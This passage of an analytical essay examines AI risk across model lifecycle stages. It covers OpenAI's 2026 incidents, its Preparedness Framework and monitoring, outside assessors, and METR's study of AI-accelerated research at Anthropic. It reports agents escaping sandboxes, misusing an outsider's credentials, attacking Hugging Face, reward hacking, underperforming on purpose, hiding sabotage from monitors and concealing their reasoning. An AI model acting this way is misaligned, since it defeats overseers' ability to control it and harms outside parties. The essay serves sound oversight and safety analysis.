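GPT-5.6 Sol complicates the division further, because it was a public system that OpenAI was running internally without its usual safeguards. Its configuration mattered more than its name, since a scheme that classified models by name would have put it in the public stage even though, as Transformer correctly said, no version available to ordinary people took part. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol repeated one of the break-ins and copied private data from Hugging Face, although the research model carried out most of the attack.

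OpenAI had good reason to remove the safeguards, because with them on, the test would have measured how well they worked instead of what a criminal who got past them could do with the model. The test was a precaution against misuse by future customers, but in running it OpenAI created the conditions for harm through misalignment. This is a problem for any scheme that assigns misuse and loss of control to separate periods, because efforts to prevent one threat can increase the other. Companies can still test dangerous abilities, but a test without safeguards needs stronger containment and closer monitoring than ordinary use does.

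OpenAI's other incidents in 2026 took place at several points in a model's life:

| Date | Model | Stage | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| By mid-May | Unreleased model known for its mathematics | Internal deployment | It got onto the internet and posted test results on GitHub, against instructions |
| 13 May | Research agent | Training | It used a Hugging Face user's exposed credentials to look for a missing file |
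| 8–13 July | Research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Testing | Their agents attacked Hugging Face |
| 19 July | Another unreleased model, related to GPT-6 Astra | Testing | Its agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI service |

On 13 May, two months before the attack, an agent used an outsider's account without permission during training, the stage that Harris and colleagues ranked as the least risky. Training also helped to cause the attack itself, which took place in testing. In one training task, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model.

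The GitHub incident is closer to the usual concern about internal systems, because OpenAI's staff were relying on the model for their work, but it did less damage to outsiders. Internal use was therefore not the most dangerous stage in these cases, though four incidents are too few to rank the stages in general.

On 19 July, the agents used a secret key and code that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's systems. Apollo had warned that a misaligned model might deliberately help its successors escape control. Here, the earlier agents ran on a different model, and apparently neither group planned for the later one to benefit. Shutting down a misbehaving model is therefore not always enough, because the next model may find the tools it left.

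The Decoder, citing METR, reported that Anthropic had also disclosed incidents in which agents escaped from isolated environments to cheat on tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI train their models separately, so a peculiarity of one research model is unlikely to be the cause. A more likely cause is the combination of tasks that reward results, agents that rarely give up, and test environments that those agents can break out of.

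## OpenAI's capability levels and stages of access

OpenAI tests its models' hacking ability because its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, ties precautions to what a model can do. The company published the policy in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. The revised version has two capability levels, High and Critical. In November 2026, OpenAI published a scheme that applies different protections to a single model at each stage from training to release.

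### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm and defines both levels for each.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help if connected to the right equipment |
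| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | Finds unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and writes working exploits without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

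OpenAI gives two signs of fully automated research. One is an agent better than any human research scientist. The other is progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months, so that an improvement like the one from its o1 model to o3 takes about four weeks.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) distinguishes High models, which could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, from Critical models, which could open new ones. In cybersecurity, for example, a High model could let criminals carry out many more of the attacks they already attempt. With a Critical model, one person might be able to break into military or industrial systems that previously only a few expert teams could attack.

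The levels also determine when OpenAI must act. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a High model and must keep the model secure during development. A company could avoid most of these duties by keeping the model in-house. For a Critical model, OpenAI also needs safeguards against severe harm during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

The division is less clear for cybersecurity, where a High model also needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI explained in 2025 that a model that can hack and work alone for a long time might get past its sandbox (the closed environment that limits what it can reach) or the monitoring, and OpenAI could then lose track of every other risk.

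That is roughly what happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, was rated High, not Critical. It was also being tested at the time, while the framework's rule on misalignment covered large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI had therefore identified the danger in its framework but attached the precaution to the wrong stage.

OpenAI has no High or Critical level for several abilities closely tied to loss of control, such as a model's ability to copy itself, resist shutdown, or undermine safeguards. It classed these as subjects for research because it did not yet think it could define or measure the threats well enough. They still affect the precautions for other abilities. If a model is High in hacking, for example, OpenAI has to show that its safeguards would work despite any ability to undermine them that testers have found.

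An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do, but OpenAI's leaders make the decision, and a board committee oversees it. The framework lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more careful than the competitor.

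### From biology to GPT-6 Astra

Biology was the first category to reach High. OpenAI warned in June 2025 that its models were approaching that level. In July, as a precaution, it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could operate a computer, as High. In February 2026, it did the same for cybersecurity with its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in about seven months. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra was Critical. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), making Astra the first model it had placed at that level.

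Astra got a perfect score on a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen some of those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 newer flaws in the software that runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate trials led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. GPT-5.5, released in April, had never completed an exploit of this kind by itself.

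These are OpenAI's own results, but the company had little reason to exaggerate them, since the rating obliged it to delay work and restrict a product. Whether OpenAI followed its own rules for a Critical model is more doubtful. In 2025, it had said it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and would halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

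According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework in August 2026. OpenAI rated Astra using the 2025 definitions. It continued work on the model, pausing only the activities that did not meet its new security requirements. These requirements may amount to the missing standard, but OpenAI wrote them when it already had a model that needed them.

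### Research, internal deployment and external deployment

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. In the research stage, OpenAI trains, tests and uses the model in sandboxes. In internal deployment, staff use it for practical work. In external deployment, people and organisations outside the company can use it too.

OpenAI uses four layers of protection at every stage, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026). It trains the model to behave as intended, restricts what the model can reach, blocks dangerous requests and actions, and monitors the model so that someone can intervene. If one layer fails, another should prevent or limit the harm. How much OpenAI relies on each layer depends on the stage.

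| Stage | What the model may reach | Main threat | Protections relied on most | Review needed to advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Restricted files and tools, with no live internet | The model escapes or contacts agents it should be isolated from | Sandboxing and monitoring | A safety review before internal deployment |
| Internal deployment | More of the internet, Slack, the company's code and its internal systems | The model bypasses security limits or sends confidential data to the wrong place | Alignment, system-level controls and monitoring | A safety review before release |
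| External deployment | Whatever customers connect it to, such as their own computers | Misuse by customers, and unauthorised actions by the model | Alignment, blocking of dangerous requests, and monitoring | None, because this is the last stage |

The entries on internal deployment follow an account by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The threats and protections for external deployment are mostly those OpenAI described when it released Astra.

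Containment is strictest in the research stage because OpenAI knows least about how the model will behave. During internal deployment, an employee who wants an agent to fix a fault in the company's software must let it read the code and may have to let it use the internet. A completely sealed sandbox would prevent most of this work, so OpenAI has to depend more on the model's own restraint. The company therefore decides in the review before internal deployment whether it trusts the model enough to give it that access.

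Releasing a model to customers gives many more people access to it than releasing it to employees. But an employee's agent may be able to reach OpenAI's code and private messages, which a customer's agent should never have access to, so a later stage does not increase every kind of access.

OpenAI's scheme treats misalignment as the main threat before release and adds misuse afterwards, much like Stephen Clare's account of training and deployment. It improves on OpenAI's 2025 framework by covering the tests and training runs in which several of the company's incidents occurred.

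The reviews are less well defined. OpenAI requires one before each move to a new stage, but says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions and that the board's committee may oversee them. It also requires safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that Sam Bowman recommended for Anthropic. If OpenAI can't make a convincing case, it is supposed to pause training or delay the release.

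### Astra's path through the stages

OpenAI published the three-stage scheme when Astra was already on sale, but Astra's development shows how the stages work. During the research stage, the Hugging Face attack and preliminary evidence about Astra's hacking ability led OpenAI to stop some training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward.

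OpenAI kept its largest planned run, for future versions of Astra, on hold until 28 August. It moved work to more isolated environments and extended monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools, including training and tests. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

Astra had to pass alignment tests before internal deployment, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). One of OpenAI's tests used the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, which the agents had been taking during the July attack. OpenAI added tempting targets in the surrounding security systems to see whether a model would attack them instead of doing its task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach these targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal OpenAI programming tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about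 half as often for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The first result is encouraging, but OpenAI had emphasised respect for security limits when training Astra, so the model may do worse in situations that look less like the July attack. The second result, the fall in flagged behaviour, could partly mean that the monitors missed more, although they examine the model's actions as well as its chain of thought. Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating plans in its chain of thought. It succeeded when OpenAI told it to underperform on tests without being noticed, and it could sometimes hide sabotage from the company's monitors.

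OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after it first announced that the model might be Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that the company had prepared for malicious users and for unauthorised actions by the model. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and more defenders were to get access later.

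In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because refusals don't stop every forbidden request, OpenAI also has other safeguards, as it did with GPT-5.5. Separate classifiers can block dangerous answers, and OpenAI can restrict accounts that it considers risky.

A monitor can stop a task if Astra exceeds its instructions, even when the customer asked for something harmless. In ChatGPT or the programming tool Codex, OpenAI may then ask the customer to review the action before Astra continues. This review isn't available in programs that use Astra without a person present, so the task ends. OpenAI warned that false alarms would interrupt some legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

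### The breach of 20 September

On 20 September, a model in training reached the internet even though OpenAI had meant to block its access completely. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes the model's task as identifying the writer of a blog post from a few biographical clues. The model was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web.

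When the searches failed, the agent guessed that the question came from a well-known benchmark and looked for the answer in a copy of the benchmark's data. The answer wasn't there, so the agent began testing the limits of its network access. OpenAI's defences blocked its first attempt to contact an outside chatbot, but the agent found a gap in the network restrictions. It tested the connection by asking for the capital of France. After receiving the right answer, it sent 18 more questions. Most contained clues from the task, but in four the agent asked for ways to reach more of the internet.

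The breach appears to have caused little direct harm, but it showed that OpenAI's safety case was wrong to assume the model could not reach the internet. The safety case had also assumed that monitoring would detect such access, and it did. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today.

Stopping the run took much longer. It should have stopped automatically but didn't, which left staff unsure whether to stop it themselves. They stopped it about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. Monitoring can limit harm only if somebody acts on the alert, and an agent trying to cause damage could have done a great deal in that time.

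OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models while it fixed the gap and looked for others. It resumed them on 1 October, 11 days after the breach. It abandoned training the model involved, even though the reward system had correctly penalised the behaviour. This suggests that penalising a model for breaking out does not reliably stop it from trying again, at least within one training run.

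OpenAI has since introduced a central system called Control Room, which can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works on the computers that run the models, so it does not depend on each research project having its own off switch. If Control Room fails, research on frontier models is meant to stop too. OpenAI also intends runs to pause automatically when monitoring detects a breach, which would avoid a repeat of the hesitation in September. But the company admits that a more capable model might still escape, and it uses its strongest models to search for weaknesses in the sandboxes.

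The breach supports OpenAI's decision to use several layers of protection, because monitoring caught what the sandbox had let through. It also shows that a careful safety case can depend on a false assumption about the company's own network. OpenAI learned of the mistake only when the model exploited it.

### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, Astra's planned successor, in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI explained in November that it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

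This is the clearest sign so far that OpenAI's reviews can stop a product. The reported fault was misalignment, a danger that the two-stage picture associates with internal systems, but here it delayed a public release. OpenAI may still use a model internally after deciding not to release it. If GPT-6.1 Astra exceeds its authority, OpenAI also has reason to restrict what it can do for staff, who may give it access to more sensitive systems than customers would.

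Commercial pressure could still weaken the reviews. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a New York Times investigation, reports that two employees warned executives months before the July attack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the employees, the executives replied that testing had to go ahead quickly so the models could come out on time, and added no further protections. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that the company took such concerns seriously but needed to move faster on security. The pauses since July suggest that OpenAI's priorities have changed somewhat, but outsiders have had to rely mainly on the company's own account of what it found and fixed.

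### Outside assessors

On 12 September, Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's pledge to give embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations: METR; Apollo Research; Transluce, which studies how AI systems behave; and Goodfire, which analyses models' internal workings.

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
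| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they can speak to |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run only; the scope of a second assessment, on monitoring, is not settled |
| Transluce | Check the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; it cannot publish results on models that are only internal |
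| Goodfire | Study models' internal workings to help correct faults during training | Its reports are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. This is much more than an evaluator normally gets before a release. The work also focuses on training and internal use, where OpenAI's incidents happened and where outsiders otherwise see very little.

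Such access could help with Apollo's assignment, which is to examine whether training rewarded models for undermining their developers, whether demanding tests can provoke that behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Tests of a finished model can address only some of these questions. A model may pass every such test even though a training task rewarded it, as one did before the July attack, for breaking into a forbidden file.

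However, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI can often approve the members of the assessors' teams and decide whom they interview. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assignment was narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed in October. An employee who noticed something odd in one training run could check another run or ask a colleague, but METR's assessors may have to leave the question open if the other run is outside their agreement.

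Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms fell well short of Altman's pledge. The assessors have no access to Slack, where much of the company's informal discussion happens, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The missing check matters because OpenAI's staff failed to act on several warnings before the July attack.

Mowshowitz also quoted three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. They considered the agreements a retreat from the pledge and thought they would make it easy for the company to hide whatever it wanted. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled outside assessors negotiating for small improvements in access although Altman had already promised far more. The three have a dispute with OpenAI, but the published terms support their main complaint.

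Apollo's agreement partly protects its independence. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a conclusion merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a removal affects its findings. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, though readers won't learn what the employee said.

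Goodfire's work is closer to consultancy than inspection, since its main purpose is to help OpenAI improve its models. The work may make the models safer, but it provides less of an outside check. The four agreements are therefore a substantial pilot scheme that falls short of the continuous, employee-like oversight Altman promised. OpenAI plans further assessments, and Transluce hopes to return for about eight weeks in early 2027 with broader access.

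### The dispute over unreleased models

On 24 November, Axios reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about what to do with unreleased models that were much more capable than the public ones. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* relays the report, which drew on more than two dozen sources. Some employees wanted the companies to keep future models in-house, while others wanted them to stop training new ones. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that the companies were considering limited access through business, scientific and mathematical applications.

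The sources described two main technical concerns. One was that reinforcement learning can encourage reward hacking, which more capable models are better at. The other was that the most advanced internal models increasingly concealed their reasoning or gave explanations designed to satisfy the people monitoring them.

These claims come from anonymous insiders and are hard to assess without the test results behind them. But they are plausible, because OpenAI had already reported that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when told to. The insiders' claims are more serious because they concern models that mislead people without being told to.

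Keeping the models internal prevents customers from misusing them. It also gives the company more time to test them and makes it harder for competitors to train their own models on their answers. Employees could use the models to improve software defences or study alignment. The case for keeping models internal is strong if the main danger is a malicious customer, as it was when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview.

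The case for keeping a model in-house is weak if the main danger is the model itself. Anthropic told Axios that a model is not safe just because it stays inside the company, and the July attack on Hugging Face is good evidence for this. An internal model could also do harm without attacking anyone. Transformer describes how it might alter a few numbers, bury inconvenient results or steer researchers towards dead ends, much as the tobacco industry spent decades spreading misleading studies about smoking. Such sabotage could spoil the safety research that was the company's reason for keeping the model in-house.

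Limited release would let more people benefit from the models while blocking the most dangerous uses. According to Axios, a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, with the help of an unreleased Claude model. An unreleased OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of other results. A mathematician could send such a model a problem and receive a proof without the model controlling a computer outside the company. Income from limited release would also reduce the pressure to sell a less restricted version.

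The restrictions would have to hold, though, and a business that wants an agent to run its software needs to give it much more freedom than a mathematician does. Limited release also barely reduces the internal risk, because the company still has to train, test and run the model. It is a reasonable way to limit misuse of a model its developer can already control, but it doesn't solve the problem the insiders described.

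The argument for stopping is that models will become harder to control as they improve. One researcher, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, expected models smarter than people to be able to "trick us successfully". Many current safeguards would then fail, because they depend on people or weaker AI systems recognising bad behaviour. If so, a company would need to stop before building such a model, since it could not rely on its tests to reveal the danger afterwards.

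Other insiders thought the problems could be fixed. They could point to Astra's better results on alignment tests as evidence of progress, although those tests are less informative if models are learning to hide their reasoning. A company that stopped alone might also leave the lead to less careful competitors, which was Anthropic's reason for giving up its unconditional pledge to pause.

Both companies told Axios they were prepared to slow down. OpenAI's spokesperson said its new safety requirements could delay releases, and Anthropic's said the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. But the pauses so far have been temporary. OpenAI resumed training in October after repairing a known gap in its network, whereas the employees who want to stop believe nobody yet has a reliable way to control the next models. Even if they persuaded their companies to stop training, staff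 would still have to decide how much access to give the existing unreleased models.

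## AI that speeds up AI research, and METR's study of Anthropic

A model used only by its developer can still help build the next one, so many stage schemes put a boundary at the point where AI does much of AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a threshold for this, and AI 2027 assigns a research speed-up to most of its models.

The reasons are much the same as in Apollo's two scenarios. Faster research leaves people less time to check each model, a flawed model may pass on its flaws to a successor it helps to train, and one company may pull far enough ahead to gain dangerous power.

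### Two thresholds for automated research

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposed two thresholds after a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, companies, civil society and policymaking. Several authors worked at Chinese institutions, including Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

A company reaches the first threshold when AI agents automate most of its internal research and engineering. It meets this definition if giving up AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers would.

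A company could cross this threshold while people still directed every project. Laying off half the staff roughly halves the work done. If agents make everyone *u* times as productive, giving up the agents divides the work by *u*, which is the greater loss whenever *u* is more than 2.

The main threat at this stage is the kind of sabotage Apollo described. For example, misaligned agents might fail to report bad behaviour when a company uses them to grade other models, or divert computing power from ordinary experiments to work out how to defeat the company's monitoring.

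Clymer and colleagues want a company to meet two conditions before it reaches this threshold. Its staff should thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its models, and should not let AI systems judge the safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust them. The company should also be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, even if the agents try to hide it. OpenAI did not meet the second condition in July 2026, when about 1,200 of its agents spent days on joint projects that nobody at the company knew about.

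The second threshold concerns AI agents that can, within about a year, improve themselves or other systems to the point where they could cause a catastrophe, such as tens of millions of deaths or the disruption of key government institutions. The agents would have to do this with help from only a handful of people with generic technical skills, and with less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training.

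At this stage, the threats are that governments and safety measures fall behind, and that a stolen or escaped model keeps improving after it leaves the company. Developers should therefore promptly tell their governments about catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research, including risks from internal models. They should also be able to protect their software against very well-funded attackers, insiders and the AI systems themselves.

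Clymer and colleagues presented the thresholds as nonbinding aids to discussion and acknowledged that nobody might ever cross the second. But they estimated that most of the safety measures would take more than two years to prepare. By that estimate, a company that started when they published the proposal in April 2025 would not be ready before the spring of 2027.

### Four measures of a speed-up

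Whether a company is near either threshold depends on how much AI speeds up its research. The most recent figures for Anthropic range from 26% to twelvefold because they measure different things.

| Measure | Figure for Anthropic | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude writes | More than 80% | Anthropic, June 2026 |
| Share of AI research that Claude "leads" | 26% | Anthropic, August 2026 |
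| Speed of research labour | About 12 times | Staff's own estimates, October 2026 |
| Speed of capability growth | About 2 times | METR, October 2026 |

The share of code that AI writes is the weakest measure of how much it speeds up research. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code as in 2021–2025, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. Writing code is also only part of research. In one of Anthropic's recurring tests, a model has to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026, but this doesn't mean that Anthropic's models improve 52 times faster.

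The share of research that Claude leads is a better measure of who does the work, but it doesn't measure speed either. If Claude leads a quarter of the projects and they are mostly the easy ones, the company's research may not be moving much faster.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a speed-up in research labour by what the company would accept in place of AI. The speed-up is fourfold if the company would be equally happy to lose all AI assistance and have technical staff who could do four hours of work, including thinking and meetings, in every hour. The author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful in the spring of 2026.

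By October, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model estimated in informal Slack polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. According to The Indian Express, this was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's gain may not speed up the whole company.

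Capability growth is how fast the models themselves get better. METR set out to estimate this measure, which matters most for oversight because it determines how soon people have to deal with a more dangerous model.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR wanted to know whether the company's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and what might stop it. METR published its findings on 5 November.

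Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, records of past improvements in algorithms, staff surveys, and internal documents on research that Claude did by itself. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff, though some sensitive topics were off limits. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to share relevant information. METR is a non-profit that takes no payment for such work, but AI companies give it free use of their models.

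METR measured capability partly with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. The scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR's overall judgement also took other evidence into account. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer to 1.3 or 3 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) pointed out that most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the study held this view.

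Suppose a company's best score on Epoch's index normally rises by 15 points a year, so a gain of 17 points takes about 14 months. If the rate doubles to 30 points a year, the same gain takes about seven months, and testers, security staff and regulators have half as long to prepare for it.

METR was confident that faster growth in Anthropic's computing power had not caused the acceleration. It roughly estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. If so, without AI, Anthropic would be improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

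METR could publish only some of its reasons for crediting AI with so much of the acceleration. The acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code unaided for hours, and researchers described Claude as a great help. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), by Rodriguez, reports that one researcher told METR that people found promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas and seeing which ones worked. People still led most of the research, with Claude as an assistant, though METR saw signs that Claude's independent contributions would soon matter more.

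METR also looked for limits that would stop progress within the next 12 months, such as a shortage of computing power, data or new ideas for algorithms. It found no significant ones, but it was not confident about this because its understanding of the possible limits had changed several times during the study.

### Why unreleased models change the trend

METR's figure includes three models that Anthropic had not released, which the report calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training the first in July and the last in September or October. Anthropic's estimate, in the document accompanying Claude Haiku 5.5 in October, was lower, at 1.7 times. METR attributed the difference to the newer models.

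Including the unreleased models raises the estimate slightly and also makes a lasting acceleration more likely. Mowshowitz notes that with only the public models, one could argue that Anthropic had made one large jump with Mythos and then returned to its old pace. In that case, later models should follow a line that is higher than the old one but no steeper. The unreleased models instead continued the steeper trend.

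People outside Anthropic could not have worked this out because they had no scores for those models. Anyone who relies on released models to assign stages would therefore detect the boundary late, and the delay would matter more as research sped up.

### What Anthropic removed

METR's full report was about 100 pages before Anthropic removed most of the key evidence. METR could describe the removed evidence only in general terms, and acknowledged that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret much of it.

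Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes in full. He accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what drove the acceleration would be commercially harmful and would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

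His argument is reasonable for training methods, but it leaves readers relying on METR for most of the evidence on whether AI caused the acceleration, which is the question that matters for a feedback loop. Readers can examine the benchmark trend and partly compare it with public data.

### How much faster the researchers must be

A twofold acceleration in capability would require a much larger acceleration in research labour. Ajeya Cotra estimated the size of that larger acceleration in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic or see the full report.

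Like AI 2027, Cotra first separated algorithms from computing power. If computing power usually provides between a third and a half of progress and does not grow any faster, algorithms must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widened this range to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and how much of it AI had caused.

Cotra assumed that researchers' labour and the chips they use for experiments matter about equally, so the pace of discovery is proportional to √(labour × chips). With the same chips, doubling the pace takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

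Finally, researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first. After several months at the faster pace, each improvement takes more work, so the speed-up in labour has to keep growing just to maintain that pace. Cotra roughly estimated a tenfold speed-up in labour for October, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day.

This is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, but neither figure is strong evidence for the other, because the polls were casual and Cotra's result depends heavily on her assumption about how much chips matter. Still, even a much smaller speed-up in labour would put Anthropic past the first threshold in *Bare Minimum Mitigations*, which is only about a doubling.

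In AI 2027's terms, doubling overall progress requires a research multiplier of about 3, which OpenBrain does not reach until January 2027. Anthropic may therefore have overtaken the scenario on research speed, where the real world had been furthest behind.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic reaches the threshold if it sees, or expects to see, capabilities improve at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The speedup must also be plausibly due to the automation of research rather than to faster growth in computing power.

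Anthropic was slow to conclude that it had reached this stage. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR also found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Benzinga (2026), the company was less confident in this judgement than before because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy to measure further improvement. In the private version, its central estimate was just under a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2.

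In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed their early-warning threshold. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

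In early November, Anthropic told investors in filings for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra read METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already met it. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic said in a later filing that it had crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expected from its next models.

The main doubt is whether the baseline was too slow. Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much, but METR warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger. Still, by Rodriguez's account, Anthropic now considers the threshold crossed, and it had little commercial reason to exaggerate.

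Anthropic had planned to make its models much harder to steal, and to monitor its AI development much more closely, before it reached this point. In the later filing, it said only that it was evaluating the implications. McCandlish had promised a report within weeks on the company's position and on new security measures.

### The case against a feedback loop

METR's report has made some of the earlier scepticism out of date. In the spring of 2026, Benjamin Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos might look like a jump because Anthropic was catching up, or because it had used an unusual amount of computing power. He doubted that AI had made the company's researchers productive enough to start a feedback loop. His view was reasonable when the evidence was essentially one model, but METR had several later models and a large amount of internal data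 to study.

Anthropic's own lower estimates are also out of date, including the public statement in August, the figure of at least 1.5 times given with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and the 1.7 times for Haiku 5.5. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and has said he was seriously wrong.

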